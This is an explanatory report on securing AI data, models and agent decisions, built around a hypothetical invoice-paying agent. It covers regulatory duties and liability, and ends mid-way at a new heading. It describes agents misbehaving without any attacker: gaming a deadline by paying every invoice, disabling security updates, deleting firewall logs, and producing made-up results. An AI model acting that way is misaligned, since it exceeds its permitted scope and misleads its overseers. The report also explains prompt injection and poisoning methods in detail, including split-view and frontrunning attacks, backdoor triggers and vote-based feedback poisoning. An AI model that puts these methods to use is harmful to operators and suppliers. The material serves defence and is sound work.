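# Securing AI data, models and decisions, and the added problems of AI agents

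## What there is to secure: data, model and decision

Securing an AI system means protecting the data it learns from and looks up, the trained model, and the decisions based on the model's output. Much of this is ordinary computer security, because an AI system runs on servers and stores files like any other software. AI systems are harder to secure for two reasons. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so there is no written set of rules to check. And in a growing number of systems, software acts directly on the model's output, such as by sending a payment or deleting a file, without a person reviewing the action first.

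### From training data to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it by having it predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, to reduce the error. The finished model is stored as a very large file of these weights. A thief can copy the file, and an intruder can swap it for another. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Most organisations therefore buy or rent a model, and some then fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own examples.

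No line in a model's weights file corresponds to a rule such as "reject duplicate invoices", and the same experts say the inner workings of models are still poorly understood. Someone who suspects that bad examples got into the training data therefore can't confirm it or rule it out by reading the weights.

In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed. The model receives text and produces a continuation based only on its weights and that text. The text it receives at one time is its context window. The window holds instructions from the operator (the organisation that deploys the system, sets its task and grants its permissions) and any outside material the task requires, such as emails or web pages. The instructions and the outside material sit in the same run of text.

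An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps, with little or no human intervention. A tool is any interface through which the agent reads or changes something outside the model, such as email, a database or a payment service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, lists more components: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

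The parts work together in a loop. The scaffolding puts the task and a list of available tools into the context window. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffolding runs that tool and adds the result to the window, and the model produces its next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Planning means splitting the task into such steps. Memory is whatever the system saves from one run and loads into a later one. Other software, not the model, accesses the bank account or the database based on the model's output, so a check could always be placed between the output and the action.

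A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent reads about 2,000 invoices a month, or 100 a working day, averaging $400 each. It checks each one against the purchase orders and pays it. The company bought the underlying model and fine-tuned it on 50,000 past invoice decisions by its accounts staff. The agent pays out about $800,000 a month, though each payment is small.

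### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm to information by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to read the information can read it. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys it without authority. Availability means that people entitled to use it can do so when they need to. All three terms appear in the US legal definition of a security incident, and each applies to data, models and decisions, though not equally well.

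For data, confidentiality, integrity and availability have their usual meanings. The invoice agent's supplier register should stay private, contain only the entries that authorised staff made, and be available when the agent looks up a bank account. For a model, confidentiality means protecting the weights from theft and preventing the model from leaking its training data, parts of which it can reproduce. Integrity means that the weights are the ones the developer (whoever trained the model or built the system around it) intended to ship. A model can become unavailable because of an ordinary outage or what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call a sponge attack, in which someone feeds the system inputs that use up its computing capacity.

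Confidentiality, integrity and availability fit decisions less well. A decision can breach confidentiality if the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, and it can fail on availability if invoices pile up unpaid. Integrity is harder to apply, because an agent can pay an invoice twice when nobody has tampered with anything. A team that checks only for tampering would miss the error.

### Why a sound model is not enough

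A company that protects only the model is still exposed through the model's inputs and outputs. On the input side, a fraudster might get a supplier's bank details changed in the register. When a genuine $400 invoice arrives and matches a genuine purchase order, the agent pays the fraudster because the bank details on file are false, even though the model worked correctly.

The output side is easier to overlook. Say the model marks an invoice "matched", by which its developer meant that the invoice and order amounts agree. Another team's payment program treats "matched" as "approved" and pays before the goods have arrived. The downstream decision, meaning the decision or action that rests on the output, was wrong even though the output was right. An agent runs many of these steps together, which leaves fewer places where a clerk might notice the error. The Center for a New American Security,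 a think tank, made the general point in *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to NIST, that traditional software executes predefined instructions while agents select their own actions, so organisations have to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the argument more formally. It divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model, through memory and tools, to the rules that govern the whole. Chu claims to prove that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. "No power" is probably too strong for real systems, because the claim depends on attacks staying inside one layer, and Chu also stresses that information crosses between layers in ways that are hard to follow. The survey is a preprint, and a single person sorted its 116 papers into layers.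 But it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a control at one layer can miss attacks at another. For example, Chu observes that harm can come from a combination of actions that were each authorised, and that an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect, and inspecting the model's weights would not reveal either problem.

So the inventory has to cover everything that the agent's decisions depend on. For the invented invoice agent it might look like this.

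| Asset | Who can write to it | What depends on it | What a fault there would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 past invoice decisions | Accounts staff, and whoever exports and labels the file | The fine-tuned weights | The model learns to approve invoices it should reject |
| Bought model | The vendor, and anyone who can replace the file or redirect the connection to it | Everything the agent does | Hidden or changed behaviour, or an outage |
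| Fine-tuned weights | The developers, and anyone with access to the model store | Every decision | As above; theft could also expose past invoices |
| Standing instructions | The team that runs the agent | How the agent treats each invoice | One wrong rule, applied 100 times a day |
| Incoming invoices | Anyone who has the accounts department's email address | The text the model reads before it decides | Payment of a false claim, or text that redirects the agent |
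| Purchase orders | Purchasing staff | The check that the company ordered the goods | Payment for things nobody ordered |
| Supplier register with bank details | Accounts staff | Where the money goes | The right amount, paid to the wrong account |
| The agent's saved notes on suppliers | The agent | Later decisions about the same supplier | One mistake repeats month after month |
| Scaffolding and connectors | The developers and outside software suppliers | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Actions that differ from what the model chose |
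| Payment credential | System administrators | The power to move money | Whoever holds it can pay without the agent |
| Payment records and logs | The payment system, the agent's software and accounts staff | The company's accounts, and any later investigation | Wrong books, and no way to trace the error |

The second column matters most. Strangers can write directly to only one asset, the incoming invoices, which go straight into the context window beside the standing instructions. The agent writes to its own notes and contributes to the payment records, so its output today becomes part of its input next month. The 50,000 decisions in the first row cover about two years at 2,000 invoices a month, and any fraud that the accounts staff missed in that time is in the file as an example of a correct payment.

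### Three sources of risk

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public what could cause these faults. (The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A recent executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) CAISI asked about the risks that come from letting a model's output control other software, and left out weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faulty login systems. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists three such risks.

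The first is hostile data given to a model in use. The standard case is prompt injection, in which text the model reads gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker could add a line to an invoice telling the invoice agent to pay a new account.

The second is an insecure model. Someone may have tampered with its training data (data poisoning), for instance by adding approved invoices from a shell company to the 50,000 past decisions.

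The third needs no attacker, because a model may take harmful actions by itself. One way is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to empty its invoice queue by five o'clock could do so by paying every invoice, including the doubtful ones.

The formal text of the request instead groups poisoning with prompt injection, as attacks on a model during training or use, and puts deliberately placed backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) in a separate class. The announcement's grouping is more useful to an operator because it sorts problems by whether the fault, when the agent runs, lies in what the model reads, in the model itself, or in neither.

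That last possibility fits badly with the habits of security teams, who are used to looking for an intruder. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. An action that follows from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor therefore counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The agencies add that the AI system is the source of an uninstructed action, whereas in an ordinary security incident a system is the target. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

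The agencies set out ten voluntary practices for such incidents, from monitoring for unexpected activity to notifying the government. They wrote these mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

### Five groups of weakness

Six cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released a second list, written from the operator's side, on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It appears in the joint guidance that supplied the parts list above and sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. NIST's list covers how trouble starts, while these groups mostly describe what lets it in or makes it worse, so the two lists overlap but don't match one to one.

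Privilege is how much the agent is allowed to do. In the agencies' scenario, which resembles the invoice agent, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Excess privilege increases the harm that all three of NIST's sources can do. But this attack began with a compromised tool, an ordinary software break-in of the kind NIST had set aside, so an operator who plans only for the three sources would miss it.

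Weaknesses in design and configuration can be exploited in a similar way. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who has taken over a third-party scheduling component uses that outdated result to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The behaviour group is the closest to NIST's list and covers all three sources. It includes prompt injection and data poisoning, but also failures without an attacker, such as an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Another of the agencies' examples falls between these cases. A malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider had no right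 to order this. The model is sound and the permissions work as configured.

Structural risks come from connecting agents, tools and outside services to one another. In such a system, a failure that no attacker caused can lead to an attack. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes several agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some of them then produce made-up results, which other agents accept as true. Finally, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

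None of the three sources has a counterpart to accountability. If several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to tell from the scattered logs which component failed. In the invoice agent's case, they would not know whether the cause was a forged invoice, a poisoned model or a badly worded instruction, each of which needs a different fix.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and spends $40,000 a working day. The small size of each payment limits the loss only if something stops one error from repeating 100 times in a day. A company that uses the agent anyway is relying on its controls to keep the risk of a sensitive task low.

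Most of the controls proposed for AI agents restrict what an agent can do or catch its mistakes, but do little to improve its choices. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The most-repeated requests, as listed in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), included narrow permissions, credentials restricted to the task, a fixed layer of software that enforces policy, monitoring with the means to undo actions, and human oversight scaled to the risk. A payment tool that rejects anything above $1,000 enforces that limit whatever the model produces. But whether the agent does what its operator meant depends on which permitted payments it makes, and the limit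 can't separate a $400 invoice that the company owes from one that it doesn't.

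## Deciding who is responsible for each part

A $1,000 cap on the payment tool protects the company only if someone is responsible for setting it and checking that it works. With AI systems, jobs like this can easily be left unassigned because several organisations are involved. One firm trains the model, another adapts it and connects it to tools, and a third may have supplied the training examples.

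Responsibility can mean the duty to look after part of the system before anything goes wrong, or the obligation to answer afterwards to whoever lost money. The duty and the obligation may fall to different parties.

### The roles in the UK code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the people around an AI system into five groups. The table below applies these groups to the hypothetical invoice agent.

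| Role | Who it covers | In the invented invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts a model or system | The model's vendor, and the company, because it fine-tuned the model |
| System operator | Whoever has responsibility for deploying the system in its own infrastructure, or does so for a client | The company |
| Data custodian | Whoever controls permissions on the data and its integrity, or sets the policy for its use | The company, and any outside source of data |
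| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | Accounts staff |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that feel the system's effects without necessarily using it | Suppliers |

The data custodian is the least familiar of these roles. Looking after data is a separate job from building a model, so the custodian could be a head of accounts who has never worked on an AI system. Custodians must make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. They also specify security controls for the data, and developers should verify that the finished system includes them. One system can have several custodians, since some of its data may come from the operator and some from public databases.

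The definition of affected entities covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, that leaves out a supplier whose money the agent sends to a fraudster, because the supplier is directly affected. The "not" may be a drafting slip, or the government may have had only indirect effects in mind.

The same wording appears in the European standard that grew out of the code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard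 to strengthen AI cyber security*.

ETSI usefully added ongoing maintenance to the operator's responsibilities and linked the roles to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Under the Act, a developer can be a "provider" and an operator can be a "deployer", or also a provider if it changes the system. But meeting the standard probably doesn't count as meeting the Act. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation.

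Of the standard's 13 principles, 12 include a note on who is primarily responsible. The exception is the principle on communicating with users. Developers and operators share responsibility for 11 of the 12, and developers alone are responsible for the one on documentation. Two companies that read only the principles could each assume that the other is doing the work.

The detailed provisions are more helpful. Developers must document the system's design, supply security updates where possible, and publish cryptographic hashes of model components (short fingerprints that let a recipient check that a file is unaltered). Operators must test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Both must give the system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The invoice company is both developer and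 operator, so it must limit those permissions itself.

End-users have few duties beyond protecting sensitive data from unauthorised access, and affected entities have none. The UK code only recommends that developers and operators support affected entities after a security incident. It says the process should be agreed in contracts with end-users, but an affected entity such as an unpaid supplier has no such contract. The code also probably doesn't cover firms that sell models without developing or deploying them, so a company that buys through a reseller may have its only contract with a firm that has no duties under the code.

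### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's summary, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying a company's suppliers resembles none of these uses, so the invoice agent is probably outside the high-risk rules. A change of use can bring a system under those rules, however, so it is still useful to know how they divide duties.

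Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It covers attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with the pre-trained components used in a system). The provider must ensure that the system meets these requirements.

If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's essential requirements, it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this rule to the AI Act. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements could still make bad decisions.

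Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor how the system runs. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant to the system's purpose. A vendor can't check this because it never sees the customer's purchase orders.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm might buy an invoice agent and later use it to decide which freelancers get more work. That could count as a high-risk employment use, and the firm would then take on the provider's duties.

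The original provider must help the new one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, lists what this help includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A buyer that ignores such a clause takes on all the duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

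The invented invoice company is in a different position because it built its own system around a bought model, so it would be the provider if it put that system to a high-risk use. It could then claim help from the vendor under another part of Article 25, which requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they release the model openly. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking these rules on cooperation and written agreements.

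None of the duties in Articles 15, 25 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or credit assessment.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems tied to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent could lose that exemption quickly if its developer keeps replacing the underlying model.

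Whatever the level of risk, providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who run and use their systems. The Omnibus clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. An invoice company in the EU would have to give its accounts staff some training, but until late 2027 at the earliest, its contracts and ordinary law would settle most other questions about who is responsible.

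### Who answers to the person harmed

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how ordinary law can settle such a question. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

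The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
2. The information was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada was negligent in giving it.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. They lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Although the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay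 C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision has limited weight because it did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out, and because Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with a clear disclaimer and evidence of careful testing might do better. Lawyer Barry Sookman's article *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on liability for pre-programmed tools.

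*Moffatt* was also about what a chatbot told a customer, and agents do more than make statements. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier to promise payment on Friday, and the supplier shipped more goods because of that promise, the case would be much like Moffatt's. If the agent instead paid the wrong account, nobody would have relied on a statement. The supplier would claim for an unpaid bill, and the company usually couldn't defend itself by saying that software had sent the money elsewhere. The reasoning in *Moffatt* supports this conclusion, because the tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as a party that could be held responsible.

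### Developer or operator

The tribunal had no reason to ask who built the chatbot or whether Air Canada could recover its money from them. Developers and operators have different interests in those questions.

The argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can change the model. An operator that discovers its purchased model follows instructions hidden in invoices can report the fault, work around it or stop using the product, but it usually can't retrain the model. A developer's repair reaches every customer at once. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve, so that operators can plan for them. This is a sensible way to share information, but if the same rule decided who pays, a developer could escape responsibility for a fault by disclosing it.

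The argument for holding operators responsible is that only they know what the system is for. The same model may draft emails for one customer and pay invoices for another, and its vendor can't choose a sensible payment limit for either. The operator also grants the permissions and benefits from the cheaper work. The case is stronger for open models, because their developers can't recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded. The UK government and ETSI both accept that some of the developers' duties fit open-source models less well.

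Many cases are easier to decide if responsibility goes to whoever could have prevented the loss with the least effort. If the invoice agent pays a false $50,000 invoice because nobody set a payment cap, the operator is at fault, since setting one takes minutes. A vendor that ships a model with a backdoor should be responsible for it, because the operator had little chance of finding it.

Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign because neither the developer nor the operator can remove the risk alone. The developer can make the model less likely to follow instructions in an invoice, and the operator can block payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier register. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The developer and operator have to divide that remaining risk by contract, and a small operator that accepts a large vendor's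 standard terms will have little say in how it is divided.

Suppliers and other outsiders are in the weakest position because they didn't agree to any of these arrangements. They can't see whether a missing payment was caused by the model's weights or the operator's permissions, and the joint guidance of May 2026 warns that even investigators with the logs may not be able to tell. If outsiders had to prove which company was at fault, many would get no compensation.

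For that reason the operator should normally compensate the outsider first and then recover what it can from the developer. Operators can fairly object that this makes them pay for faults they couldn't have found. The objection is strongest when the developer's contract caps its liability at a small sum, which also gives the developer less reason to fix the fault. Article 25 won't solve this even once it applies, because the agreements it requires cover information, access and assistance and don't have to settle who pays.

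### Assigning the parts of the invoice agent

In the invented case, the company is the developer, operator and data custodian. Listing "the company" as responsible for almost every asset would be accurate but useless, so the table below names a position in the company for each one. The person in that position doesn't have to do the work, but must have the authority to change the asset or stop its use. The last row adds the agent's decisions, because the inventory listed only what those decisions depend on.

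| Asset | Accountable party | Gap that often remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 past invoice decisions | Head of accounts, as data custodian | Nobody rechecks old decisions before developers train on them; some examples may come from a contractor |
| Bought model | The vendor | The vendor updates the model, and the company's earlier tests no longer apply |
| Fine-tuned weights | Head of development | Vendor and company each blame the other's training |
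| Standing instructions | Manager of the team that runs the agent | A developer edits them to fix a bug and doesn't tell the manager |
| Incoming invoices | Head of accounts | The senders have no duty to keep the agent secure |
| Purchase orders | Head of purchasing | Staff create orders after the invoice arrives, so the check proves nothing |
| Supplier register with bank details | Head of accounts | Nobody confirms a change of account with the supplier |
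| The agent's saved notes | Manager of the team that runs the agent | No person writes the notes, so no person thinks to review them |
| Scaffolding and connectors | Head of development | An outside supplier changes a connector without notice |
| Payment credential | Head of IT | Other programs use the same credential |
| Payment records and logs | Financial controller | The team that runs the agent can edit the record of its work |
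| The payments | Finance director | Another agent's output triggers a payment that no person asked for |

The person or team accountable for material can't always be whoever writes it. With incoming invoices, for example, the head of accounts can't control what strangers send, but can decide how the company receives invoices and what checks they must pass before the agent acts on them.

For two of the gaps, naming someone in a table is not enough. The first is training data from a contractor. Suppose the company had too few examples of rejected invoices and bought 5,000 more. The contractor was a data custodian while it controlled those examples, but its staff may have labelled them carelessly or taken them from another client without permission. The standard requires developers to document where they got public training data, but only recommends recording the sources of fine-tuning data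 in general. The company must still carry out due diligence on an outside provider. It would be wise for the contract to state where each example came from, who labelled it, and who pays for retraining if the examples turn out to be bad. The head of accounts should then approve the purchased file before the developers use it, as with the company's own records.

The second gap appears when one agent acts on another's output. For example, the purchasing department might install its own agent, which marks goods as received when a carrier's website shows them as delivered. The invoice agent reads that mark and pays. One day the website is wrong, and the company pays $400 for an empty box. Purchasing can say its agent copied the website correctly, and accounts can say its agent followed the rule.

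The standard's roles don't settle who is responsible, because they describe the people around one system, and this fault lies in the connection between two. ETSI does require an inventory that includes the connections between assets, which would at least reveal this one, but someone must still be responsible for it. The simplest rule is that whoever controls the payment tool is responsible for every payment made through it, whichever agent requested the payment. The finance director would then have a reason to find out how the purchasing agent uses "received" before letting that status trigger a payment.

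## Protecting the data a system learns from and looks things up in

Training data changes a model's weights, so a bad record can still influence the model's behaviour after someone deletes it. Data that an AI system looks up while it works goes into the context window instead and affects only the decisions for which the system retrieves it. Strictly, data poisoning means tampering with training data, but researchers also use the term for planting false documents in a store that a system searches. In both cases, the attacker must be able to write to the data.

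### Training data from the web

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page might contribute to a model. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. One of their methods, split-view poisoning, targets datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the content. A curator checks a page and lists its address. Later the owner lets the domain expire, and an attacker buys it and replaces the content. Developers who then download the dataset get the attacker's version. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists.

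Their other method, frontrunning, targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets false text into the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, repeats the estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

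An attacker may be able to poison training data without buying a domain or editing an encyclopedia, by posting through public discussion interfaces, which let strangers add text to other people's websites. Developers filter what they collect, however, and may discard the planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating whether such text would survive collection and filtering, and concludes that the attack is feasible.

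### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to plant enough poisoned text to make up a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, and larger models would take more.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mainly its weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean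 text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

The researchers used a harmless backdoor, designed to make a model write gibberish after seeing a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

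To test each model, they compared its continuations of 300 clean passages with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would corrupt about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training set. That is more than 1,000 times the share those 250 documents made up.

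They then checked whether the result depended on the gibberish. Starting from a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Anthropic titled its summary of the study "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", which goes further than the evidence. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and neither backdoor did anything an attacker would want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as sending private data to an attacker.

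The study also didn't establish whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In a simplified test, the researchers trained the German-switching model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But they knew which behaviour to train against, unlike a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor.

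Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is probably getting any chosen page into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### Whether a backdoor reaches an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour and a full training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the web text and taught the models to download and run a program from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

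The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once, which favours the attacker. They defend this by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. When they instead hid a rare string of symbols in the material attached to an unrelated task, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5%.

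How well the poisoning worked depended heavily on the form of the documents. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and a compromised agent produced a rate of only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% rate came from ordinary-looking prose, such as a software changelog, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a belief. A filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would miss the more effective prose documents.

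Using fewer documents made the attack much weaker. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent issued the harmful command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those short documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap in results, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every attack.

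In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a subtler attack depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than on a fixed count, and that none of the checks they ran on the data alone reliably stopped it. Given these studies, it is safest to plan as if a small amount of poisoned data could do harm even in a large, otherwise clean dataset.

### Fine-tuning records and user feedback

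Fine-tuning sets are smaller than web data and fewer people can write to them, but each record has more influence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In the smallest set, it ranged from 20 examples at a high rate to 90 at a low one.

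The invented invoice company's 50,000 past decisions fall within that range. A shell company that sent two invoices a month could have contributed about 50 approved ones over the two years the decisions cover. The shell company's name would then act as the trigger, and the model might learn to approve any invoice from it. The fraudster wouldn't need access to the training file. Nobody has shown that 50 examples would be enough to teach this behaviour, but the invoice company has no good reason to assume they wouldn't be.

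Outside contractors who write or label training examples can alter the data more directly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 showed a model refusing harmful requests. The researchers added a trigger phrase to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Altering a modest share of the examples was enough to create a working backdoor that was hard to notice. A later stage of training uses pairs of answers labelled better and worse, and the researchers poisoned that stage too by swapping the labels on some pairs.

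User feedback can give similar power to people outside the company. Some developers let users vote answers up or down, then train the model on the votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user could exploit this. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the user can write prompts that sometimes draw out a false statement, then vote for the answers that contain it. Training on those votes changed the model for everyone. The researchers used this method to insert made-up facts and false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

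Suppose the invoice company gave suppliers a button for disputing a rejected invoice and retrained the model on the results every quarter. Any supplier could then add to the training data. The NSA advises organisations to protect feedback to the same standard as training data and to retest the system whenever they add any. Under that advice, a clerk would settle each dispute before it became a training example.

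### Document stores that the system searches

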